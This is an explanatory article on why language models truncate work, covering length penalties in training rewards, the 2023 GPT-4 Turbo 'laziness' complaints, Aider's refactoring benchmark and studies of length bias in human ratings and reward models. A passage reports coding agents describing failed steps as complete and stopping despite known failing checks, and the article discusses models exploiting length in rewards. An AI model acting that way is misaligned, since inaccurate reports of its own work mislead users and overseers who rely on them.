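# How length penalties and token budgets lead language models to leave work unfinished

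## What truncated work is, and what could cause it without a motive

Large language models produce text in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word long. A recurring complaint is that the models leave work unfinished, which users call laziness. The word became common in late 2023, when programmers complained that OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo gave them comments where they had asked for code. *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (Ma and Liu, 2025) uses it for answers that end too soon or carry out only some parts of a request. "Truncated work" is a more neutral name for any output that leaves out part of what the user asked for, whatever the reason.

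Suppose a programmer pastes in a file of 300 lines and asks for the whole file back with one function changed. The new function takes 20 lines, and the other 280 need only copying. The answer can fall short in several ways:

- The text breaks off at line 210, halfway through a statement, because the software reached a limit on output. This is a hard cut-off.
- The new function appears in full, and a comment such as "rest of code here" stands for everything else. This is elision, which leaves material out and marks the gap.
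- All 300 lines come back, but the new function contains only a comment or an empty stub. That stub is a placeholder.
- The answer ends tidily after line 150, with no limit reached. This is an early stop.
- The model writes the new function and offers to do the rest later, or explains that the file is too long for one reply. This is an offer to do only part.

*Leveraging Design-Aware Context in Large Language Models for Code Comment Generation* (Mitra, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) describes a case very close to this example. The researchers gave five models C and C++ source files and asked for them back with comments added. DeepSeek-R1 replaced the bodies of functions with "{...}". DeepSeek-R1 and Codestral 25.01 also dropped whole functions, while three OpenAI models kept the core code but lost macros, the named shorthands that a compiler expands. A function dropped without any marker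 doesn't fit neatly into any of the five forms, and it is probably the hardest omission for a user to notice. To measure the loss, the researchers divided the size of the returned file by the size of the original, after stripping comments and blank space from both. The ratio fell steadily as files grew. They report this as a side observation in a paper about comment quality and do not test what caused it.

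Models can also damage a file by corrupting its content, not just by omitting some of it. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) split the damage from delegated editing into deleted content and corrupted content. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while frontier models mostly corrupted the content they kept.

Models sometimes offer to do only part of a task when the requested output is very long. *LIFEBENCH* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) asked 26 models for texts of set lengths between 16 and 8,192 words and searched the answers for phrases such as "exceeds the capacity" and "a single response". It counted an answer with such a phrase as a direct refusal if it was under 100 words, and as a "refusal with attempt" if it was longer. Such answers became much more common at requested lengths above 4,096 words and averaged more than 10% at 8,192. A keyword search misses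 answers that stop early without comment, so the true rate of truncated work was presumably higher. The models tested are also well behind today's.

### Telling a hard cut-off from the rest

When a program requests text from a model, the response includes a field that records why generation ended. OpenAI's *Chat* reference calls this field finish_reason. Its value is "stop" when the model reached a natural end and "length" when the output hit the maximum number of tokens set in the request. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists "end_turn" for a natural end and "max_tokens" for the limit. It also lists a value for answers that fill the context window, the total amount of text the model can handle at once, including both prompt and answer. Output can also be cut off in the middle of a tool call, the structured message a model uses to run a program or edit a file. In that case, Anthropic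 advises retrying with a higher limit.

This field identifies only hard cut-offs. Its value is "stop" or "end_turn" whether the model finishes the answer, leaves out part of a file, writes a stub, stops early or offers to do half the job.

*LatentMD* (Lee and Kang, 2026) gives some idea of how common cut-offs are. Lee and Kang asked nine models for Markdown documents containing code examples and capped every answer at 7,168 tokens, the largest value that would fit Gemma 2 9B's small context window. On the main set of 2,160 prompts, Gemini 2.5 Flash hit the cap in 12.3% of responses, ranging from 2.2% for Shell to 26.1% for Go. Each of the other eight models hit it in under 1%, and GPT-4o never did. Gemini's answers to the same prompts were two to three times as long, and some repeated a single character until they reached the cap.

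So the model that most often returned an incomplete document was the wordiest of the nine. A hard cut-off is not evidence that a model tends towards brevity, and here the cause was a tendency to write at length. A higher limit would let many of these answers finish, though not the loops, whereas the other forms need a different remedy.

### How a model gets its habits

In the other forms, the model itself produced the ending or the gap, so the cause must involve what the model learned or what its prompt contained. Developers train a model in stages, and each stage can affect how much it writes and where it stops.

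1. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. One of the tokens marks the end of a text, so stopping is a prediction like any other. Models fresh from this stage often return nothing at all when a coding prompt ends with the mark that closes a code block, as *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) reports. Elision is in the data too: programming tutorials and forum answers routinely print the changed lines and wave at the rest.
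2. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. It picks up their tone and layout, and also their typical length.
3. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, people compare pairs of answers and say which they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those preferences and turns them into a score. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely.
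4. Developers also use reinforcement learning with other graders, a grader being whatever scores an output in training. For code it may be a set of tests, and for mathematics a program that checks the final answer. The model produces many complete attempts, called rollouts, and training raises the probability of the ones that scored above the rest.

None of these stages measures completeness as such. Completeness matters in the last two only as far as it moves the score. Now suppose that the developer finds the outputs too long and subtracts a penalty for length. Let $S$ be the grader's score, $n$ the number of tokens in the output and $\lambda$ the penalty per token. The reward is

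$$R = S - \lambda n.$$

Cutting a passage of $k$ tokens reduces the length penalty by $\lambda k$ and lowers the score by $s$, the amount that the passage contributed. The cut raises the reward whenever $\lambda k > s$. Since $s$ is zero both for padding and for working code that the grader never checks, cutting either one raises the reward by $\lambda k$.

Suppose the 300-line file averages ten tokens a line, so the full file takes 3,000 tokens, while the new function plus a "rest of code here" comment takes about 210. Suppose also that $\lambda$ is 0.0001 and a correct answer scores 1. If the grader checks only the new function, both versions score 1, but after the penalty the full file's reward is 0.70 and the elided version's is 0.98, so training will favour elision. If the grader runs the file instead, the elided version fails and its reward is slightly below zero, while the full file's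 is still 0.70, so training with the same penalty will favour writing the full file.

A model trained under pressure to be brief learns to leave out anything that adds less to its score than its length takes away, which may be padding or part of the task. Raters who prefer brief answers would push the model in the same direction as an explicit length penalty, and so would a rule that fails every rollout over some limit. A model that learned to leave out parts of a file under a lenient grader may keep doing so for a user who needs the file to run.

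Anthropic's documentation describes a small example of truncated work that can be explained without supposing the model wants to save itself effort. Claude sometimes returns an empty answer of two or three tokens after a tool has run. This often happens because the developer's program has been inserting user text after every tool result, and Claude follows the pattern by ending its turn. The developer can fix this by sending the tool results on their own.

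Coding agents, which are models that work in a loop of editing files and running commands, also provide some direct evidence against effort-saving as a general motive. *Termination Lag* (2026) recorded when each run first reached a correct fix. In the main settings, a median of 35–60% of the steps in each successful run came after that point. The agents spent most of those steps on checking and exploring, and sometimes broke the fix. A system trying to save effort would be unlikely to behave this way, although the finding covers only successful runs.

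*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) gave nine recent models chains of large programming requests and allowed two to four hours for each step. Only 12% of failed steps ran to within five minutes of the time limit. In 52% of failed steps, the agent's final report described the step as complete and mentioned nothing missing. Agents typically stopped once the public tests or their own tests passed. In one case, the public tests for a page-layout engine contained 2 checks on floating elements and the hidden tests contained 22. The agent passed the public tests but got the sizing wrong.

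Together, the two studies suggest that an agent stops when its own checks pass, which is late if the work was already right and early if the checks covered too little. This explanation requires neither a motive nor length pressure, but it doesn't account for another 26% of failed steps, in which the agent listed failing checks or missing features and stopped anyway, with a median of 66 minutes left.

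### Where length pressure comes in

Length pressure can be applied during training, as in the arithmetic above. A habit learned this way becomes part of the model that every user gets. Users may be able to counteract it with a prompt, but they cannot remove it.

Pressure to be brief can also come from instructions and settings at the time of use, and it lasts only while they are in place. A company may put "be concise" in the hidden instructions that precede every conversation, or tell the model how many tokens it has left. OpenAI offers a "verbosity" setting with low, medium and high values, which affects the level of detail without imposing a hard limit.

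Finally, the software around the model can enforce a limit, as Lee and Kang's did. Such a limit may leave no trace in the model's input, in which case it can only cut the output off, without influencing how the model writes. OpenAI lists cost and speed among the reasons to control length, since customers pay by the token and shorter answers arrive sooner. It offers a setting for the maximum number of output tokens but none for the minimum, so a customer who wants a long answer has to ask for one in the prompt.

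The same token cap can apply in more than one of these places. A cap of 8,000 tokens is a software limit when a customer sets it. If a developer uses that cap during reinforcement learning and gives a failing score to every rollout that hits it, the cap becomes training pressure, and the finished model may write short answers even where no cap applies.

### Three tests for a claimed cause

When a model under length pressure leaves things out, the pressure may not be the cause. Three questions help to decide whether it is.

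One test is whether the model completes the work once the pressure is removed. This is easy to check for a software limit or an instruction. Checking for training pressure requires a second model trained without the penalty, which usually only the developer can produce. A weaker version of the test, which only asks the model for a fuller answer, can mislead. When Ma and Liu asked GPT-4o for a 1,000-word essay, it wrote 326 words. When they added an instruction to be as exhaustive as possible, it wrote 988. This shows that the model could write the essay, but the instruction pushed it towards length without removing any known pressure, and Ma and Liu also raised the temperature, which controls randomness. On another of their three prompts, the "exhaustive" answer was shorter than the plain one, at 269 words against 299.

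If length penalties or token budgets cause omissions, a stiffer penalty or a tighter budget should produce more of them on the same task. Mitra and colleagues found more missing code in longer files, and Zhang and colleagues found more refusals at longer target lengths, but in both studies the task itself grew. Longer tasks are also harder, so neither result shows that omissions increase with the pressure to be brief.

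Whether the omitted part is long or difficult can help distinguish length pressure from a lack of ability. Length pressure should remove long stretches even when they are easy, because omitting them saves the most tokens, while a lack of ability should leave gaps at the hard parts even when they are short. The function bodies that DeepSeek-R1 replaced with "{...}" needed only copying, which suggests length pressure, though copying thousands of tokens accurately also takes skill. *Athena* (2025), a study of a system that generates apps with a language model, suggests a lack of ability. The generated apps averaged 4.0 navigation errors each, and the vast majority were placeholder comments where the code for moving between screens should have been. Much of the supporting code was often already there, and the missing piece was the logic that triggered the move, so leaving it out saved few tokens.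 The researchers suspect that models see too little interface code in training. The placeholders also appeared after the researchers had told the model to stop inserting "TODO" comments.

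## GPT-4 Turbo's placeholder code, 2023 to 2024

Complaints about GPT-4 Turbo made "lazy" a common word for language models. OpenAI released the model as a preview on November 6, 2023, and advertised it as more capable than GPT-4 at a third of the price for input and half the price for output. Within about three weeks, users were posting examples of work it had left unfinished.

Digital Trends' *Here’s why people are saying GPT-4 is getting ‘lazy’* (2023) collected several complaints. Rohit Krishnan said that ChatGPT called a file too long to convert and wrote only the first three lines of a table. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, repeated data analyses from July and found that GPT-4 understood the job as well as before but "keeps telling me to do the work". The app developer Nick Dobos asked for the game Pong in SwiftUI, Apple's toolkit for building interfaces,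 and got code full of placeholders and to-do notes. ChatGPT kept adding them after he told it to leave them out.

These reports are anecdotes, and they describe different kinds of truncated work that may not share a cause. People had been calling GPT-4 "dumber" since July, when Peter Welinder, a vice president at OpenAI, suggested that heavy users might perceive a decline that wasn't there.

### What OpenAI said, and what it left out

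On December 8, OpenAI replied through ChatGPT's account on X that it had not updated the model since November 11, that the laziness "certainly isn't intentional" and that model behaviour "can be unpredictable" (OpenAI, 2023). In a follow-up, which Search Engine Roundtable (2023) reproduced, the company added that perhaps only some prompts gave worse results, and that staff and customers might take a long time to notice. In another post, which CFO Dive quoted, OpenAI described training chat models as "not a clean industrial process". It wrote that two training runs on the same data can produce models with noticeably different writing styles and refusal behaviour.

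OpenAI denied that the change was intentional but did not name a cause. A developer who had penalised length to get rid of padding could have posted the same words in good faith, since it would not have intended the placeholders either. If the November 11 date is right, no new version of the model arrived in late November, when the complaints piled up, so any trained habit was already there. The date does not rule out a change to ChatGPT's hidden instructions, which a company can edit without changing the model. If the laziness came from ordinary variation between training runs, as hinted in the third post, length pressure may have played no part.

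On January 25, 2024, OpenAI released a new preview model that, according to the company's *New embedding models and API updates* (2024), completes "tasks like code generation more thoroughly" and is "intended to reduce cases of 'laziness'". The Verge's *OpenAI cures GPT-4 ‘laziness’ with new updates* noted that OpenAI did not explain what it had updated. On February 4, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said GPT-4 "should now be much less lazy" (Nagpaul, 2024, *Sam Altman says ChatGPT ‘should now be much less lazy!’*), but he gave no cause either.

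OpenAI acknowledged the behaviour and tried to fix it, but never disclosed whether GPT-4 Turbo's training reward included a length penalty, how long the training examples were, what OpenAI told its raters about length, or what it changed in January. OpenAI's written rules on length came later. Any argument for or against length pressure as the cause therefore has to rest on what outsiders could measure.

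### Aider's refactoring benchmark

The best outside measurements come from Aider, an open-source tool that lets programmers edit files by chatting with a model. Its developer, Paul Gauthier, was already testing models on 133 short Python exercises, but GPT-4 Turbo left code out of only two or three. Those exercises had the most code and involved refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does. Gauthier's *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy* describes a benchmark made entirely of such tasks.

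Gauthier used a script to search nine popular Python projects for methods, which are functions that belong to a class. Each method had to have roughly 100 to 250 nodes or more in the abstract syntax tree, the structure Python builds when it reads code, in which each name, call or operation is a node. The class had to be at least twice as big as the method, and the method could not use the object it belonged to, so that it would work just as well outside the class. The script found 89 suitable files. In each task, the model has to turn one method into a standalone function outside its class and update the calls to it.

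Moving a method out of a class and into a new function is nearly all copying, so a model that writes "…include original method body…" inside the function has skipped most of the work. The automatic test uses the fact that syntax trees leave out comments, so a function with only a comment for a body has hardly any nodes. It checks that the edited file is valid Python, that the new function has about as many nodes as the old method, and that the class has shrunk by about the same number. A pass shows that the code is still there and in the right place, but not that the refactored program works. Gauthier also counted the tasks in which the model wrote lazy comments of this kind.

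Gauthier ran the tasks with two edit formats. In Aider's older format, the model writes pairs of blocks, one with the lines to search for and one with their replacement. The newer format is the unified diff, which the version-control program git uses to display changes, with a minus sign before each removed line and a plus sign before each added one.

| Model | Edit format | Score on 89 tasks | Tasks with lazy comments |
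|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | search/replace blocks | 20% | 12 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | unified diff | 61% | 4 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | search/replace blocks | 26% | not reported |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | unified diff | 59% | not reported |

The first two rows are for the same model with the same training, yet the number of tasks with lazy comments fell by two thirds with the diff format. The format didn't much reduce how much the model had to write, since both formats require it to write out the method about twice, once to remove it and once to add it. This counts against the simplest training explanation, that a length penalty left GPT-4 Turbo with a fixed tendency to avoid writing long code.

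Training for short answers could still have caused the placeholders, because models can learn habits that depend on context. If OpenAI's training favoured short answers in conversation, the habit might weaken in text that doesn't look like conversation. Gauthier offers a similar explanation, that a diff is normally input for a program, which needs every line, whereas a person reading a chat can fill in a gap. But pretraining could have taught the same distinction without any length pressure, because people often abbreviate code they post for others, while git never abbreviates the lines in a diff.

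Aider's own instructions may also confound the comparison. According to Aider's *Release history*, the version that added support for GPT-4 Turbo also began to "ask for more concise SEARCH/REPLACE blocks". If that request was still in the prompt two versions later, when Gauthier published the comparison, the older format included a small brevity instruction, and some of the improvement might come from dropping it. Gauthier doesn't report a run that separates the effect of the format from the effect of that instruction.

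The jump from 20% to 61% also overstates how much of the problem was laziness. The number of tasks passed rose from about 18 to about 54, a gain of about 36. Only 12 tasks originally had lazy comments, so fixing all of them would explain at most a third of that gain. Most of the rest presumably came from edits that Aider could now apply. Aider's *GPT code editing benchmarks* had already found that a complicated output format both worsens the code and makes the model more likely to break the format, and either problem can make a task fail. Aider also began tolerating flawed diffs. When Gauthier switched that tolerance off, editing errors on the older exercises rose ninefold. The direct evidence on elision is the fall in tasks with lazy comments from 12 to 4, and with counts that small, luck may have contributed.

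Pleading with the model lowered its scores with both formats. Gauthier's prompt claimed that the user was blind, had no hands, would tip $2,000 and was traumatised by truncated code. Prompts about being tireless and diligent didn't match the gain from diffs. One user had reported success with a similar plea, replying to OpenAI's December 8 post that telling ChatGPT "I don't have fingers" made it write everything out.

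Comparing models is more informative about training than comparing formats, and the table shows little difference between the two models. The June GPT-4, which predates the complaints, did slightly better than GPT-4 Turbo with the old format and slightly worse with the new one. But 28% of the files were too big for the June model's context window, so it could score at most 72%. On the files that fit, it passed about 36% with the old format and 82% with diffs. GPT-4 Turbo may have done worse on those files, but Aider's article doesn't break down its results that way or count the June model's lazy comments. We therefore cannot tell from the benchmark whether GPT-4 Turbo was lazier than the model it replaced.

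GPT-3.5 had already been leaving out code. Aider's release history lists a stronger prompt to stop it from "skipping/eliding code in replies", six releases before the tool supported GPT-4 Turbo. The January model did not clearly fix the problem. A post on the forum of the code editor Cursor repeated Aider's finding that the update had made it worse, and a summary by Best of AI gives the April GPT-4 Turbo model, the laziest of the line, a score of 34%.

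### The 4,096-token cap

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Turbo Preview* lists a context window of 128,000 tokens for the model but an output cap of 4,096. Some developers discovered the cap by accident. In *Gpt-4-1106-preview Context Length?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one gets an error after setting the maximum output to 6,000 tokens.

At ten tokens a line, 4,096 tokens is about 410 lines of code. Dense code might use 15 tokens a line and sparse code eight, for a range of roughly 270 to 510 lines. The context window has room for about 12,800 lines at ten tokens each, so a user could paste in a program some thirty times longer than the model could return in one reply.

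For requests to rewrite a file, though, the new cap was hardly tighter than the earlier limit. The June GPT-4 had a window of about 8,000 tokens for prompt and answer together. The file and its rewritten copy had to share that window, which left about 4,000 tokens for each. The new cap was more restrictive only for users who sent a short prompt and wanted a very long answer.

The larger problem with this explanation is that a cap cuts an answer off abruptly and doesn't insert a comment in the middle of an otherwise complete one. For the cap to lead the model to write a placeholder, the model would need some information about the cap, from its prompt or from training.

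The placeholders also seem to have appeared when the complete code would have fitted well within the limit. OpenAI published no figures on the length of lazy answers, but Aider's tasks allow a rough estimate. A syntax-tree node corresponds very roughly to one token of code. Even at two tokens per node, writing a 250-node method twice takes about 1,000 tokens, a quarter of the limit. Some of the methods were larger, but most of these answers should have fitted comfortably. Dobos's Pong should have fitted too, since a basic version needs perhaps 200 lines.

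Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet behaved differently under the same limit. In June 2024, the Aider user vessenes (2024) reported in *Sonnet 3.5 is using a lot of output tokens* that the model kept hitting a cap of 4,096 tokens when asked for large changes. This suggests that a model under this cap will write until it is cut off unless something else makes it stop. However, this is one user's report about a model with different training, so it can't show what GPT-4 Turbo would have done with a higher cap.

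OpenAI did not raise the output cap when it tried to fix the laziness. The January model still returned at most 4,096 tokens, according to documentation quoted in a forum thread titled *GPT 3.5 Turbo is Lazy when Generating Code*. The company evidently thought it could reduce the problem without raising the cap.

### The December test

By early December some users were wondering whether ChatGPT was doing less work because of the holidays. The idea is somewhat plausible, because ChatGPT's hidden instructions included the date, and a model trained on human writing might have learned that people do less in December.

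The developer Rob Lynch tested this on December 11 by repeatedly sending GPT-4 Turbo the same programming task, a machine-learning problem to solve without libraries (Willison, 2023). The system prompt, the instructions that precede the user's message, gave the month as May in half of the runs and December in the other half. With 477 completions in each condition, the mean length was 4,298 for May and 4,086 for December, a drop of 4.9%. A t-test, which compares two averages, gave a probability below 0.00000023 of seeing so large a gap by chance.

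Lynch's post gives no unit for the lengths, but they are almost certainly in characters. Wccftech's *A Statistically Significant Test Proves That OpenAI’s GPT-4 Turbo is Particularly Lazy* reported the December figure as 4,086 tokens, which is just under the cap. The unit cannot be tokens, because the May figure of 4,298 is above the cap and an average cannot exceed the largest value allowed. At three to four characters per token, 4,298 characters is about 1,100 to 1,400 tokens. The answers were therefore typically around a third of the permitted length, and the gap between the two months was about 50 to 70 tokens, or roughly six lines of code.

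Ian Arawjo, then a postdoctoral researcher at Harvard, could not reproduce the result. According to DailyAI's *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?*, he objected that response lengths don't follow the bell curve that a t-test assumes, and he found no significant difference using a test without that assumption. Science Times (2023) reported an update that still found no effect at a sample size of 240.

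The failed replication is a more serious objection than the one about the bell curve, because with 477 values in each group the averages roughly follow a bell curve even when individual lengths don't. Lynch's figures imply that the length of single answers had a standard deviation of about 630 characters. If the effect were real and as large as Lynch measured, a repeat with 240 answers per condition would detect it about 19 times in 20. If 240 was the total for both conditions, the chance drops to about three in four. One failure is therefore decent but inconclusive evidence against the effect, and differences between the two prompts could also matter.

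Even a real effect would explain little about the placeholders, because Lynch measured length and did not count them, and code can be 5% shorter and still complete. Matei Zaharia, a Berkeley computer scientist and chief technology officer of the data company Databricks, told CFO Dive that training text written in December might be less detailed, but that the difference was small enough to be chance.

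### What the public evidence could test

80 Level and Digital Trends both reported that some users suspected OpenAI of deliberately shortening answers to save money on computing. OpenAI had this incentive with ChatGPT Plus, whose subscribers paid a flat fee. The incentive was weaker for OpenAI's programming interface, where Aider found its placeholders, because users there paid $30 per million output tokens and a shorter answer brought in less revenue. OpenAI could still have trained one model for both products with the subscription service in mind. Only internal records could test that, and the only direct statement about it is the company's denial of intent.

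ChatGPT's hidden instructions cannot fully explain the placeholder code, because Aider sent its own prompts and still got lazy comments on 12 tasks. Mollick had wondered whether the cause was an overloaded system or an unannounced change to ChatGPT's prompt, and noted that the mobile app used a prompt that led to shorter answers. Such instructions may have made the problem worse for people using the app.

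Testing counts against the output cap as an explanation for the placeholder code, at least as a limit imposed by the software. A cap of the same size during training could still have taught the model to keep answers short, and no public evidence rules that out.

Two explanations hold that GPT-4 Turbo was imitating people. The first is that it did less work in December because people do. Anyone with access to the model could test this prediction, and it has mostly failed. The second is that it abbreviated code because programmers do so when they write to each other. This explanation fits both the improvement with diffs and the earlier trouble with GPT-3.5, and it doesn't require any length pressure.

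Training with a length penalty would explain much of the same evidence. In Aider's tasks, GPT-4 Turbo left out long, easy passages, which is where such a penalty would cause omissions. This makes the penalty a plausible cause, but there is no direct evidence for it. Only OpenAI could have tested it directly, by training a second GPT-4 Turbo without the penalty. Outsiders could at most train a smaller model with and without a length penalty and run Aider's tasks on both versions, to see whether the penalty can make a model leave out code.

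## Human raters, reward models and the correction of length bias

In October 2023, a month before GPT-4 Turbo came out, Singhal, Xu and colleagues reported in *A Long Way to Go* that much of what RLHF achieved came from making answers longer. This gave developers who wanted to fix the problem a reason to penalise length. The finding also counts against the idea that RLHF makes models lazy, because it means that human feedback usually pushes them to write more.

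### How much of RLHF's gain was length

Singhal and colleagues trained small models (Llama-7B) on three sets of comparisons. WebGPT has 19,600 human comparisons of long answers to questions. Stack has 100,000 pairs of answers to technical questions, ranked by upvotes. RLCD has 40,000 pairs of assistant replies, which a language model wrote from prompts asking for better or worse answers. For each set, they trained a reward model, then used the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO to train a language model to score higher on it.

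The reward models gave longer answers higher scores, and training lengthened answers from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. To find out how much of the rise in score came from length, the researchers sorted answers into 20-token bins and compared scores from before and after training within each bin. Almost none of the gain remained on WebGPT. About half remained on Stack, perhaps because its answers started close to the length limit and had little room to grow.

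They then threw away the reward model and rewarded length alone. With $n$ for the number of tokens and $L$ for a target length, the reward was

$$R^* = 1 - \left|\frac{n}{L} - 1\right|.$$

| Dataset | Correlation of reward with length | Share of reward gain left within length bins | Win rate after full RLHF | Win rate after length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 0.72 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
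| Stack | 0.55 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 0.67 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The win rates are against the model before RLHF, so 50% would mean no improvement. Rewarding length alone reproduced three quarters of the improvement on WebGPT and all of it on the other two datasets. OpenAI models judged the answers in place of people, and they may favour longer answers, but that can't fully explain the result. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight answers from the model before RLHF gave 141-token answers that won only 48% of the time, while training on the length-only reward gave 118-token answers that won 56%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the model learned to write more descriptively because another part of the training kept it from repeating itself.

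The reward models turned a slight preference for longer answers in the comparisons into a strong one. The longer answer won 55.7% of the comparisons in WebGPT, 59.6% in Stack and 63.1% in RLCD. But the reward models barely learned most of the comparisons, and the ones they predicted confidently were mostly those where the longer answer had won. When they were confidently wrong, it was usually because they had scored the longer answer higher. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) found a similarly strong link between length and reward in 4,000 outputs, using a reward model trained on comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness.

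### When people prefer shorter answers

Later work on human ratings mostly confirms the preference for length. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed scores that 1,396 people gave in late 2023 to 29,347 answers from 21 models. They compared answers to the same prompt and controlled for which model wrote each one. Of the twelve features they measured, length had the strongest link with the score. An answer one standard deviation longer scored about 5.6 points higher out of 100. But the median answer had only 57 words, so the preference may well not extend to outputs as long as a 900-token file.

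Keyword rules identified requests for longer or more detailed answers from 24% of participants and requests for shorter ones from 7%. The rules miss most indirect requests, so both true figures are probably higher. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight when they rated. Extrapolating the fitted trend suggests that even someone who asked for brevity every time would be roughly indifferent to length.

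Expert raters prefer more verbose answers, but slightly less strongly than non-experts do. In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) measured how strongly raters' choices coincided with particular traits, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no relation. For choosing the more verbose answer, two groups of experts scored 0.30 and 0.32, and two groups of non-experts scored 0.37 each. GPT-4 Turbo, acting as a rater, scored 0.38. Votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two unnamed models, scored 0.16.

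Length matters much more in some datasets than in others. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examined a dataset in which chosen answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a gap of under 2%. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), annotators compared outputs whose quality the researchers had deliberately varied, and length could account for about 66% of the annotators' advantage over chance in picking the better output. That estimate depends on an assumption about how length affects choices. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the winning answers to clinical questions were systematically longer, even where they were no safer.

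Some evidence suggests that people prefer concise code. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) grouped the preferences behind Chatbot Arena votes by topic. In computer science and AI, the "concise" group emphasised concise code and explanations, along with short replies in general. Across all topics, though, voters favoured thoroughness as well as conciseness. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) assumes that people prefer concise code because it is easier to read and maintain, but doesn't measure whether they do.

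Unlike an elided file, concise code does the whole job in fewer lines. Still, a rater who reads two replies without running them might prefer the one that shows only the changed function, because it is quicker to check. Thousands of such preferences could teach a model to elide code. Neither study of code preferences tested this, which would require comparing complete and elided versions of the same file.

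Annotation guidelines can also affect which answers raters consider verbose. Those for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) require annotators to judge verbosity against what the prompt calls for, so two answers of equal length can get different ratings. A complete 900-token file isn't verbose if the user asked for the file, but a penalty that counts only tokens would be the same for it as for any other 900-token answer.

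If raters mostly reward length, plain RLHF should train a model to write out the whole file and then pad it. A tendency to leave things out would have to come from raters who prefer short replies, from tasks such as coding where brevity is good style, or from the developer's correction for length bias. The correction is the easiest of these to study because researchers have published many versions of it.

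### Subtracting length from the reward

The simplest correction subtracts a fixed penalty $\lambda$ for each token, so a reply with score $S$ and length $n$ earns the reward $R = S - \lambda n$. This can rank a complete answer above both a padded one and an incomplete one, but only if $\lambda$ falls within a certain range. Suppose a user asks for a whole file and a reward model scores three replies. The complete file scores 8.0 and takes 900 tokens. The padded file adds needless commentary, scores 8.3 and takes 1,200 tokens. The elided file leaves parts out, scores 7.0 and takes 300 tokens.

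| Penalty per token | Padded file | Complete file | Elided file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **8.30** | 8.00 | 7.00 |
| 0.0005 | **7.70** | 7.55 | 6.85 |
| 0.0013 | 6.74 | **6.83** | 6.61 |
| 0.002 | 5.90 | 6.20 | **6.40** |

The padding adds 0.3 points for 300 tokens, so it lowers the net score once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.3/300, or 0.001. The code missing from the elided file adds 1.0 point for 600 tokens, so including it lowers the net score once $\lambda$ exceeds 1.0/600, or about 0.00167. The complete file scores highest only when $\lambda$ is between those two values.

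That range depends on how much the reward model lowers its score for the missing code. If it ran the file and gave the elided version 2.0, the complete file would stay ahead of the elided one until $\lambda$ reached 0.01. If it deducted little and gave 7.8, no penalty would put the complete file first, because the missing code would add less reward per token than the padding. The top-scoring version would change directly from the padded file to the elided one at a $\lambda$ of about 0.00056. The range also differs from prompt to prompt, while the developer typically sets one $\lambda$ for all of them.

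Singhal and colleagues tried a penalty of this kind,

$$R' = R + \left(1 - \frac{n}{N}\right)\sigma,$$

where $N$ is a length they did not want answers to exceed and $\sigma$ is the recent spread of the rewards. Each token therefore costs $\sigma/N$. On WebGPT and Stack the training failed to raise the reward at all. On RLCD the answers averaged 72 tokens, against 94 without the penalty and 59 before RLHF, and the simulated raters preferred the unpenalised model's answers 56% of the time. The penalty took back some of the length that RLHF had added, but didn't push the model below where it had started.

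More worryingly, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Bias Substitution* that a strong length penalty made a model recall facts less accurately and state more confidence in its answers. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO, an algorithm that samples a group of answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They did four runs each with no length penalty, a weaker one and a stronger one. The stronger penalty cut the average answer from 204 tokens to 170. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, but accuracy on TriviaQA, where the model has to produce a fact itself, dropped from 56% to 41%. They argue that a length penalty discourages hedging, which reward models tend to score lower anyway, so training shifts the model towards sounding sure.

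This is good evidence that a length penalty can damage answers, since the runs without it stayed at the original model's level. It isn't evidence of truncated work, because a TriviaQA question has one short answer that can hardly be half finished, and the training capped every answer at 256 tokens, far too few for a large file.

A gentler form of subtraction first estimates how much of the reward is due to length. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) takes the average reward of answers of similar length as the bias, $b(n)$, and uses

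$$R' = R - b(n).$$

The method doesn't require anyone to choose a per-token penalty, and it improved results on RewardBench, a test of reward models, by an average of 3.11 across 33 reward models. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) instead trains a small model to learn the relation between length and reward, which may not be linear.

$b(n)$ can also absorb real quality, because answers with more in them are often both longer and better. Lamparth and colleagues retested the calibration method on five reward models. Over all answers to a set of general prompts, it cut the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, which are what training compares, the four newer reward models ended up with negative correlations, between −0.07 and −0.23, so they tended to score shorter answers higher.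 On mathematics problems, all five tended to score longer answers higher. A correction that looks neutral on average can therefore create a preference for brevity on some kinds of prompt.

### Separating length from quality

Another approach changes the reward model so that it scores length and quality separately. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, give it two outputs, a quality score $q$ and a length score $\ell$. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, the reward is

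$$R(x,y) = q(x,y) + w(x)\,\ell(x,y).$$

Training pushes the correlation with the number of tokens towards zero for $q$ and towards one for $\ell$. The weight $w(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so the reward model can learn that some requests call for long answers. An earlier method, ODIN, discards the length score $\ell$, which amounts to setting $w$ to zero for every prompt.

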